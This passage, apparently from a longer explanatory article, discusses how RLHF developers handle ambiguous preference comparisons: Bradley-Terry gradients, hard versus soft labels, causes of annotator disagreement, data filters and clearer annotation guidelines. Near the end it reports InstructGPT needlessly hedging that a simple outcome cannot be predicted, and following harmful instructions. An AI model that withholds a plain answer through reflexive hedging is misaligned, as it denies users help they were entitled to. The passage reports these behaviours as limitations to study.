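# What to do with ambiguous comparisons in RLHF data: leave them out, clarify the guidelines, or keep them with uncertain labels

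## How comparisons train a reward model, and what makes some of them ambiguous

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they define, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with much of ChatGPT's success and describes it as one part of a longer training process today.

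A comparison is ambiguous when careful annotators who follow their instructions would not reliably pick the same response. The two responses may be about equally good, the request may have two readings, the guidelines may not cover the case, or the annotators may want different things. Developers can leave such comparisons out of the training data, clarify the guidelines and have annotators label them again, or keep them with labels that express the uncertainty. Each choice changes what the reward model is trained to fit.

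### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and then proceeds in three steps.

Developers first collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows two scales for this judgement: a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which has no midpoint, so annotators must favour one response. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training. This produces a hard label, which marks one response as the winner with full weight.

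In the second step, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra output layer that produces a single numerical score for a prompt and a response. To fit it, developers adjust its parameters until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

The third step trains the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would wander off towards whatever strange text happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the objective as

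```
expected score − (1/η) × KL(policy, starting model)
```

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and η sets how weak the penalty is.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in this pipeline: every annotator has a preference between the two responses, the task captures that preference, and combining annotators' conflicting answers recovers the truth. They accept that these assumptions are reasonable when one response is clearly better, but at least one tends to fail when the comparison is ambiguous.

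### What one comparison does to the scores

The most common kind of reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers A with probability

```
P(A over B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))
```

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

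If an annotator chose A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is −log σ(d). If the annotator chose B, it is −log(1 − σ(d)). Now suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A and the rest prefer B. The expected loss is

```
L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))
```

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). Putting these in gives the gradient with respect to the difference:

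```
L′(d) = −p (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p) σ(d) = σ(d) − p
```

So the gradient is just the predicted probability minus the actual share. When the prediction is too low, training widens A's lead, and when it is too high, training shrinks it. The expected loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means

```
d = log(p / (1 − p))
```

There is only one such point, because the second derivative, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is always positive. For p = 0.5 the best difference is 0, for p = 0.6 it is 0.41, and for p = 0.9 it is 2.20. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives the same result in terms of divergence, which for a single pair is zero only when the true and modelled preference probabilities are equal.

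When a comparison has a single hard label, p = 1 and the formula has no finite solution. The gradient σ(d) − 1 is negative at every finite d, so increasing the difference in A's favor always lowers the loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) objects to hard labels in general because they set the target probability to 1, which only an infinite difference can reach, even when the annotator found A only marginally better.

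In practice, several things limit how large the difference gets. The reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so updates from other comparisons counteract those from this one. The gradient also shrinks as the difference grows, from 0.5 at d = 0 to 0.1 at d = 2.20. And developers usually make a single pass through the data, which Lambert describes as a guard against overfitting. These limits aren't always enough. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the optimum finite.

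The third step determines how much this matters for the finished language model. Under the objective given above, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(η × score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B. With η = 1, a score difference of 0.41 makes the policy produce A and B at odds of 3 to 2, which matches the annotators. With η = 10, the same difference gives odds of about 58 to 1. With no penalty, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. A difference of 0.41 then has the same effect as one of 2.20. The policy can therefore end up always giving the same response even when the reward model represents a close call accurately.

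### Three annotators against two

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement about length with two real responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Response A uses 356 words to go through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Response B answers in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose five annotators compare them and three choose A.

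The table gives the gradient for four ways of handling the pair, at two values of the current difference. Training widens A's lead when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive.

| Treatment of the pair | Target for P(A over B) | Gradient at d = 0 | Gradient at d = 2.20 | Best difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | none | none | none | set by other comparisons |
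| Majority vote | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | no finite value |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Label of 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.41 |

Dropping the pair is different from labeling it a tie. A reward model trained without the pair will still score both responses, and it will score A much higher if long answers won most of the other comparisons. A tie label pushes the two scores closer together, and at d = 2.20 it has the strongest effect of any treatment in the table.

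The majority vote discards the two dissenting votes, so the pair enters the data as if all five annotators had chosen A. The label of 0.6 is a soft label, which gives each response a probability of being the better one. It keeps A's score slightly higher but stops the gap from growing. Developers can get the same effect without soft labels by entering all five votes as separate hard labels. Three gradients of σ(d) − 1 and two of σ(d) add up to 5(σ(d) − 0.6), so the best difference is again 0.41, and the pair has five times the weight.

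Five votes are also a small sample, and this affects the treatments differently. Suppose 60% of all suitable annotators would prefer A. A majority of five then favours A only 68% of the time, and the hard label points to B in the other 32% of cases. Over many such pairs the errors partly cancel, but the reward model fits a win rate of 68% and learns a reward difference of 0.77, nearly twice the correct 0.41. One vote per pair would do better here, since single votes over many similar pairs average out to 60%. Soft labels also average out to 60%, but each is a rough estimate for its own pair, because an evenly split population will still produce a 3-to-2 result, in one direction or the other, five times out of eight.

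### Six sources of ambiguity

The ratio of votes doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the two responses, says it is difficult to tell whether disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven annotation quality. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes dividing disagreement into noise and signal. Lapses of attention, mistakes and unclear guidelines cause noise, which better procedures can remove. Signal comes from the annotators' own beliefs and experience. This is a sensible start, but it counts both a typing mistake and a missing rule as noise, though they need different fixes. Disagreements can be divided more finely by asking what would settle each comparison.

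Sometimes the responses are nearly equal. Lambert shows two very close answers that test versions of ChatGPT gave a user side by side. More votes on such a pair would mostly confirm that about half of annotators prefer each response. Letting the annotator answer "tie" resolves the ambiguity.

When a prompt is underspecified, the user has the missing information. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a database server would, while the other prints the server's command prompt and asks what comes next. Both are fair readings, and a clarifying question could establish which one the user had in mind, but more annotators or better rules could not.

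A rule gap is a case that the annotation guidelines don't cover, or cover only vaguely or inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point to the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. In an example from Lambert's textbook, someone is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and one reply is blunt while the other is warm. Those annotators would disagree about which reply is more helpful. The guideline writers can close the gap by stating which meaning to use.

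Differences in taste or values remain even when everyone understands the request and the rules. Lambert illustrates taste with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, asking which is better. For values, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government, which one response refuses and the other answers enthusiastically. No fact about the responses would resolve these disagreements. The developer needs to decide whose preference the model should follow, or find a way to follow several. A company can write a rule about such refusals to settle the label, but the annotators would still disagree about which answer they like.

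Incomparability arises within one person's judgement, when they cannot say that either of two options is better or that the two are equal. For example, one car journey may be faster and another safer. To compare them, the person needs to decide how much safety they would give up for a given gain in speed.

The last cause of disagreement is annotator error. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer that response. This comparison isn't strictly ambiguous, since careful annotators would agree after a second, better-informed look, but in the data it has the same 3-to-2 split as the others.

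The necklace pair could belong almost anywhere in this list. The two annotators who chose B may like short answers, may have thought that the guidelines reward brevity or that the user wanted a one-line verdict, or may have stopped reading A halfway. Identifying the cause is hard even for people who set out to do it. *Diverging Preferences* reports a test in which three of its researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new disagreements from each of two datasets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 and 0.58, partly because many disagreements have several causes.

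Showing the same pair to the same annotator twice can detect some sources of ambiguity but not others. Ghafouri and colleagues use such checks to find annotators who have no real preference and whose answers change from one occasion to the next. But an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass, so the check won't reveal the gap in the guidelines. How often each source occurs is disputed, and the best treatment depends heavily on it.

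### Indifference and incomparability

A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent a pair without a winner only as a reward difference of zero. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this treats indifference and incomparability as the same thing. They let the judge answer that A is better, B is better, the two are equivalent (indifference), or none of these (incomparability).

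In their account, each option has a list of utilities, one for every objective. A judge is indifferent when the options match on all objectives, and finds them incomparable when each option beats the other on at least one. In the speed and safety example, the judge is indifferent if journey A's utilities minus journey B's are (0, 0), and finds the journeys incomparable if the differences are (+3, −3). The differences sum to zero in both cases, so a model with a single score gives each journey a 50% chance of being chosen and cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability.

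A small improvement to A distinguishes the two cases. If A improves by 0.1 on both objectives, the differences become (0.1, 0.1) and (3.1, −2.9). A now wins on every objective in the first case, while the objectives conflict as strongly as before in the second. A tie label is therefore accurate for the indifferent judge, but it records the torn judge as calling the responses equal, which that judge never did.

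Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the answer "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences across objectives spread further apart. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves properly at the extremes has a convex loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. With three or more objectives, the comparisons no longer determine what the individual objectives are. The developer must also fix the number of objectives beforehand, which is plausible for driving but much less so for "a good answer". They support the method with proofs and a small grid-world illustration, so whether the distinction would improve a language model's reward model remains open.

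They also separate two causes of incomparability. A judge may decline to choose because the objectives really conflict, or because the information is incomplete, the request is ambiguous or the judge is somewhat irrational. Their model deals only with conflict. They object to the usual practice of discarding all such pairs, since a refusal to choose shows where the objectives conflict. They cite Christiano and colleagues as an example of this practice.

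### The labels of 2017

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this method up to deep reinforcement learning, working with simulated robots and Atari games, and they already had to deal with unclear comparisons. Annotators watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them.

The researchers stored each judgement as a pair of clips with a probability distribution over them. A preferred clip received all the probability, and clips judged equally good received half each. The researchers left incomparable pairs out of the database. The loss was the same L(d) as above, with the stored probability in place of p, so a label of 0.6 would have worked without changing it. In a footnote about simulated judgements, the researchers say that ties still provide significant information as long as they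 are not too common.

They also adjusted for error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This changes the predicted probability from σ(d) to 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95. The adjustment matters most when a label contradicts a confident reward model. At d = 5, a label for B produces a gradient of 0.99 in the plain Bradley-Terry model but only 0.11 with the adjustment, so an accidental label has much less effect on training. The adjustment changes little for close calls. For a 3-to-2 split, the best difference moves from 0.41 to 0.45. It also assumes the same error rate for every pair, although some pairs are more ambiguous than others.

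The scheme also included clearer rules. The instructions for the one-legged "Hopper" robot put movement to the right first and used height as the tiebreaker when two clips were about equal on that. Ranking the objectives this way lets annotators compare clips that might otherwise have been incomparable. The rules for the Atari task had a gap for clips that begin with the player's character already dead, and a list of frequently asked questions filled it by having annotators treat such clips as average play.

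These instructions also somewhat weaken Drago and colleagues' complaint. The button for incomparable pairs was labeled "can't tell", and annotators were meant to use it when they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, such as when a pendulum had swung off the screen. Most of the comparisons the researchers discarded probably lacked information the annotator needed, and few involved real conflicts between objectives.

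All three treatments thus appear in one paper, but it doesn't show which of them helped. Its ablation experiments vary six other parts of the method, such as which clips to show, but not the treatment of ties and incomparable pairs. Later work on language models kept the pipeline and the formula but mostly dropped the middle labels. Lambert describes reducing each comparison to a chosen and a rejected answer as the most common practice, and Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard when several annotators judge the same pair. Under those conventions, the necklace pair is simply recorded as a win for the 356-word answer.

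## The case for leaving ambiguous comparisons out

Developers can delete the necklace comparison instead of deciding which response won, and many routinely delete comparisons like it. When two responses are close in quality, the label mostly reflects who happened to judge them. A hard label hides this, so training widens a score difference that another annotator would have reversed. The reward model can still learn what people want from pairs in which one response is plainly better, and those pairs have fewer wrong labels. Dropping the close pairs should therefore do little harm.

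The best supported part of this argument is that close labels are unreliable. Collecting more votes per pair helps only slowly. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating the true share of annotators who prefer one response to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 annotations for a pair that splits 90 to 10 and 97 for an evenly split pair.

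The claim about hard labels is weaker, because errors in the labels of many similar pairs partly cancel out. It is more convincing for small datasets, which have few similar pairs to average over. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains on 6,766 pairs.

Some types of prompt yield more clear pairs than others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the same NVIDIA team. Judgements on its general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those on multilingual prompts cluster around no difference. The team suspects that the two annotation companies trained their staff differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Developers can also produce clear pairs on purpose. For Llama 3, Meta had annotators improve some of the responses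 they had just chosen, creating a third response that should be better than the other two.

Defenders of exclusion can argue that a smaller dataset need not produce a worse reward model. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained the same Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. The model reached 88.8% with HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs and 73.9% with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 160,000. But HelpSteer2 also has responses from stronger models, several annotators per response, and ratings instead of simple choices, so its filters may explain only a little of the difference.

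### Four places to drop a comparison

Different filters catch different kinds of ambiguity. They can remove a comparison when an annotator skips it, annotators disagree too much, the two responses look too similar, or a trained reward model gives both responses nearly equal scores.

| Filter | Mostly removes | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator skips the pair | Incomparable pairs, pairs beyond the annotator's knowledge, requests that the annotator finds unclear | Differences in taste or values, unnoticed rule gaps, confident errors |
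| Annotators disagree beyond a threshold | Differences in taste or values, requests and rules that people read differently, errors by some annotators | Errors that all annotators share, near-equal pairs on which they agree by luck |
| Responses are too similar | Near-equal responses, some incomparable pairs | Strong preferences in opposite directions, rule gaps, confident errors |
| Reward model finds a small gap | Near-equal responses, kinds of pair on which earlier labels split | Any pair on which the model is confident, even if the label is wrong or disputed |

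Annotators can skip ambiguous comparisons only if they notice a problem. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could skip tasks they felt unable to rate, and OpenAI gave its InstructGPT annotators a similar instruction for unclear inputs. The advantage of skipping is that annotators know when they are hesitating, and nobody can tell that from their votes later. But an annotator who thinks of only one way to read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" will choose a response without hesitating.

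NVIDIA also limited the ways annotators could avoid choosing between two responses. Wang and colleagues did not let annotators rate the responses as equal, to discourage fence-sitting and make them look harder at small differences. Annotators could reject both responses only when both were too bad to compare. After skips and rejections, fewer than 10% of the samples had under three usable annotations.

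Meta filtered Llama 3's preference data by how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Annotators could rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and Meta trained its reward model only on pairs with one of the two stronger ratings. This works for near-equal responses, but not for the video game about overthrowing the government, where one annotator may rate the refusal significantly better and another may rate it significantly worse. Either rating would keep the pair in the data.

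How a developer measures similarity also matters. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each response on its own before comparing the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who dropped every pair with equal ratings would lose many usable comparisons.

### How NVIDIA's disagreement rule works

For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three closest ratings. It then removed pairs whose remaining ratings differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Counting the other quality checks, NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations they collected. Excluding pairs at this stage saves no annotation money because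 the developer has already paid for the labels.

HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues average the three closest scores for each pair and round the result. They drop pairs whose three scores span more than two points, which removes 10% of the pairs. They also drop pairs whose average rounds to zero, because they think such labels may add noise. This removes 22% of the remaining pairs. Together the two filters remove about 30% of all pairs.

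Once the spread is limited to two points, the average of three scores can round to zero only if they are slight preferences in opposite directions, such as −1, −1 and 1. This cut is therefore well suited to removing pairs of near-equal responses, but it misses some. If the three annotators are in effect choosing at random between the two slight preferences, they all agree one time in four, and the pair stays in the data as a unanimous slight preference.

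The limit on the spread can only remove pairs with fewer than five scores, such as the team's own example of −3, −1, 2 and 3. Among five annotators, at least three must be on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side are never more than two points apart. Suppose three annotators score necklace answer A as "better" and two score B as "better". The three closest scores are the ones for A, the other two drop out as outliers, and the pair enters the training data as a clear win for A, just as it would under a majority vote.

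Removing disagreement raises agreement whatever the quality of the labels, so the agreement figures that Wang and colleagues cite as a sign of reliable data are weak evidence for it. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after they selected the closest scores and limited the spread, and 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. Three annotators scoring at random would reach a kappa of about 0.8 on the pairs that passed the spread limit. However, only 28% of their pairs would pass, compared with 90% of NVIDIA's. This higher pass rate is better evidence that NVIDIA's annotators were responding to something real, even if the extra annotators helped some pairs to pass.

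HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the same two filters and tightens another rule, and a single vote of "neither response is valid" now removes the pair. The team published the pairs that average to zero but doesn't train on them, so other developers can still use them, for instance as ties.

A rule that removed every pair with a real disagreement would exclude far more data. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs, meaning that annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. How much data a developer loses therefore depends largely on where the threshold for exclusion is set.

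*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied a consensus rule to a benchmark. Three annotators judged the two responses in each comparison by a written criterion, and could answer "tie". The researchers discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were invalid and then another 15% because the preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. Exclusion is easier to defend in a benchmark than in training data, because a test question needs an agreed answer. The conflicts also suggest that clear instructions may not end disagreement, since these annotators had a criterion written for each pair.

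### Why a large score gap might help

Lin and colleagues propose filtering by the gap between a reward model's two scores, and they derive the idea from the loss. Write d for the score of the labeled winner minus the score of the loser, and p for the share of annotators who would choose that winner. Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss L(d), but with one hard label per pair it minimises −log σ(d). The mismatch between the two is

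```
L(d) − (−log σ(d)) = (1 − p) × d
```

Lin and colleagues square this mismatch and average it over the dataset, which gives them

```
mean squared mismatch = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(d²)
```

where E is the average over all pairs and Var is the variance. The bracket is small when annotators agree strongly on most pairs. If p is 0.6 for every pair, it equals 0.16, and if p is 0.9 for every pair, it equals 0.01. Consistency matters too. A dataset in which every pair has p = 0.8 gives 0.04, while one that is half 0.6 and half 1.0 has the same average but gives 0.08. From this the researchers conclude that developers should prefer pairs with large and consistent preference differences.

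The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that each pair has one label, and that the label always names the more popular response, so that p is at least 0.5. Splitting the average into two factors also requires p and d to be uncorrelated, but in the Bradley-Terry model p is σ(d), which rises with d. The mismatch for a single pair is therefore (1 − σ(d)) × d, which is zero for a perfect tie, peaks at 0.28 when p is about 0.78, and then falls. Judged by the value of the loss, near-ties are among the least harmful pairs in the dataset.

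Gradients, which determine how the model changes, better support the conclusion that hard labels on near-ties push the scores furthest from where they should go. A hard label changes the gradient from σ(d) − p to σ(d) − 1. The difference is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for an even split and only 0.1 for a 90-to-10 split.

This still assumes that the label matches the more popular response. Lin and colleagues also describe each label as a single random draw from the annotators' preferences, in which case some labels will match the less popular response. The gradient is then correct on average, but it has noise with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90 to 10 split. This noise averages out over many comparisons, so the argument for exclusion is stronger for a small dataset than for a large one.

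### Testing the score-gap filter

To apply the filter, Lin and colleagues train a first reward model on all the data, compute the absolute gap between its two scores for each pair, and train a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. Because the gap is absolute, the filter keeps a pair even when the first model scores B far above A and the label names A. It will also keep the necklace pair if the first model has learned to give long answers higher scores.

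To check whether the gap tracks ambiguity, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. The gap is therefore a rough guide to ambiguity at best, and repeated answers from one model measure that model's consistency, which may differ from agreement among people.

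The main experiment used HH-RLHF and three small language models. For each model, the researchers trained reward models on between 40% and 100% of the data, keeping either the pairs with the largest gaps or a random selection. They then trained policies with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the best win rate under each treatment, with the share of the data kept in brackets.

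| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| open_llama 3B v2 | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Filtering beat random selection at nearly every size. It also raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6% with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the researchers reversed the filter and kept only the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably the strongest evidence here that reward models learn little from low-gap pairs.

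The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers picked the best share for each model after seeing the results, and it ranged from 40% to 60%. For Mistral, discarding 40% of the data at random raised the win rate by 4.5 points over using all of it, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Filtering would also probably help a cleaner dataset less than it helps HH-RLHF, which Wang and colleagues list among the early datasets with low-quality labels.

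On held-out comparisons, reward models trained on filtered data picked the preferred response barely more often than the other models did, but they gave it a higher average probability. Lin and colleagues call this average "calibrated accuracy" and count its rise as an improvement, but it shows that the models became more confident with almost no gain in how often they were right. The added confidence could still help the policy, which learns from the scores, but it could equally make a wrong score more harmful.

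Win rates also fell when the researchers kept too little data. They suggest that the most clear-cut pairs teach a simplified version of what people prefer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving out ambiguous pairs does almost no harm.

### Disagreement and error

One objection to these filters is that they delete genuine disagreement along with mistakes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA acknowledge that a wide spread of scores suggests either a very subjective task or annotators who missed something important, and their rule removes both. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit as a compromise, because ratings can also differ because of individual preference. Defenders can reply that a single score cannot represent two groups who want different things, so leaving the pair out at least avoids teaching the model that one group is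 right.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a much narrower filter. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, so its predictions can reflect uncertainty about a response. To prepare the data, the researchers had GPT-4o grade every response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, then converted the average grade to "good", "normal" or "bad". For tasks such as mathematics and coding, they checked the responses against known answers and downgraded wrong ones to "bad". They removed a pair only when these levels contradicted its label, for example when the chosen response was "normal" and the rejected one "good". Less than 0.1% of the samples had such a contradiction.

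The filter can be this selective because it uses a separate grade for each response as well as votes. These grades can expose a label that makes no sense, which a vote count cannot do. Developers who want to delete errors but keep disagreement could collect such grades for the pairs they would otherwise throw away.

But the paper covers only a narrow kind of disagreement. In its example, one annotator rates the two responses "good" and "normal", and another rates them "good" and "bad". Both prefer the same response and differ only on how much better it is. If the second annotator had rated the other response higher, the paper would class that judgement as an annotation error. In the necklace comparison, with A as the label, the two annotators who preferred B would count as mistaken. The paper therefore answers the objection when annotators differ on the strength of a preference, but not in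 the harder case where they choose opposite responses.

The share of contradictions is also tiny partly because of where the data came from. Most of the 130,000 pairs come from two public datasets. One is UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 supplied the judgements, so GPT-4o was partly checking the output of a closely related model. The other is Skywork's preference dataset, which had already been filtered. According to Wang and colleagues, Skywork's developers combined selected datasets, including HelpSteer2, so the pairs that NVIDIA had removed from HelpSteer2 were already missing. Even for the paper's own role-play data, the researchers accepted a quality level only when at least two experts agreed on it.

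## The case for clearer guidelines, and how far rules can go

Filtering out a disputed pair doesn't reveal why the annotators disagreed. Often they disagreed because nobody had decided what the model should do. The guidelines told them to reward helpful answers and penalise harmful ones, but the request brought these goals into conflict, and each annotator had to choose between them alone. Dropping the pair leaves that question open, and users will keep sending such requests. Advocates of clearer guidelines want the developer to decide, write the decision down, and have annotators label the pair again.

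Clearer guidelines help most when a comparison is hard because the existing rules don't cover it. No rule can make one of two nearly identical responses better, and a rule about taste only replaces the annotators' taste with the developer's. How much clearer guidelines can achieve depends on how many hard comparisons come from missing or unclear instructions, and on whether people who read the same instructions then choose the same response.

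### Relabelling a refusal

In the earlier example, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government, and one response refuses while the other answers. Suppose three of five annotators choose the answer and two choose the refusal. The developer can flag this pair only because several people labeled it.

The next step is to find out why they split. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that when guidelines are supposed to determine the label, a disagreement means either that annotators misapplied them or that the guidelines were inadequate. The developer can tell which by asking each annotator what instruction they relied on. Suppose the three cite a guideline about helping with creative work, and the two cite one against promoting violence. Neither guideline mentions fiction, so the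 rules have a gap. If the guidelines did cover fiction and two annotators had overlooked it, they would need training rather than another rule.

The developer then fills the gap with a rule such as "Fiction may depict political violence. Prefer a refusal only if the other response contains instructions that would work outside the story." Annotators relabel the pair, along with every earlier pair that the new rule affects. Skipping the earlier pairs would lose most of the benefit. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 similar pairs with one vote each, and 60% of the votes favor the compliant answer. Suppose also that the new rule raises this share to 95% wherever annotators apply it. If they relabel only 200 of the pairs, the overall share rises to 67%, and the score difference that best fits the votes goes from 0.41 to 0.71. If they relabel all 1,000, it reaches 2.94.

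Finally, the developer measures agreement on new pairs, with annotators who took no part in the discussion. Those who did take part may agree only because they remember how the argument about the video game was settled. If the new annotators still disagree, perhaps over what "would work outside the story" means, the developer goes back to diagnosing the cause.

Suppose all five annotators now choose the compliant answer. If the developer had written the opposite rule, all five might have chosen the refusal, and the reward model would have learned the reverse preference. Agreement would be perfect either way, so the loop can test whether a rule is clear but not whether it is good.

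### How OpenAI revised its instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and amended the instructions when they were confusing or inconsistent. The flagging step was weak because, to save money, they had only one person label most comparisons and so couldn't see whether annotators would disagree on them. They would have learned of many gaps in the instructions only if an annotator noticed one and asked.

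Annotators skipped requests that were very unclear, but milder cases stayed in the data. They tagged 7.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous. The tag describes the prompt, so it doesn't show how many comparisons were ambiguous. A clear request can still produce two equally good answers, or two answers that people rank differently because their values differ.

In one revision, the researchers replaced the question of whether a response was "potentially harmful", because it required annotators to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. A toxic paragraph does damage in a chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity detector. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Annotators can answer most of these from the text alone,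 but one of them, whether the response gave harmful advice, still required speculation about how the text would be used.

Ouyang and colleagues also had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. In the final evaluations, annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers say is what they really cared about. Doing this in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, and they left that for later work. They therefore trained the reward model on a rule they didn't think was the right one. As a result, the models follow instructions in most cases even if this could cause harm in the real world, which the researchers describe as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

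Under the written rule for trade-offs in the final evaluations, annotators had to rank the more truthful and harmless response higher unless three conditions held: the other response was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. When two responses were similarly helpful but bad in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, and marked a tie if they couldn't tell which that was.

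This rule resolves much of the video game comparison, since the compliant answer is much more helpful and game design is hardly a high-stakes domain. But the original five annotators could still split 3 to 2 over whether a cheerful plan for a fictional coup is "only slightly" less harmless than a refusal. The same instructions listed overly long answers as unhelpful, but that would not have settled the necklace comparison either, because the annotators would still have to decide whether 356 words is too long.

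All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they should do, yet annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Near-equal responses probably explain part of the disagreement, but the survey also suggests that annotators can all find instructions clear and still apply them differently.

Clear rules can also have side effects. InstructGPT sometimes responds to a simple question by stating that there is no single answer, even when one is fairly obvious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers had told annotators to reward responses that acknowledged uncertainty (epistemic humility). They suspect that annotators therefore favoured answers that hedge and that the reward model learned this preference.

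### Ranking, splitting and adding context

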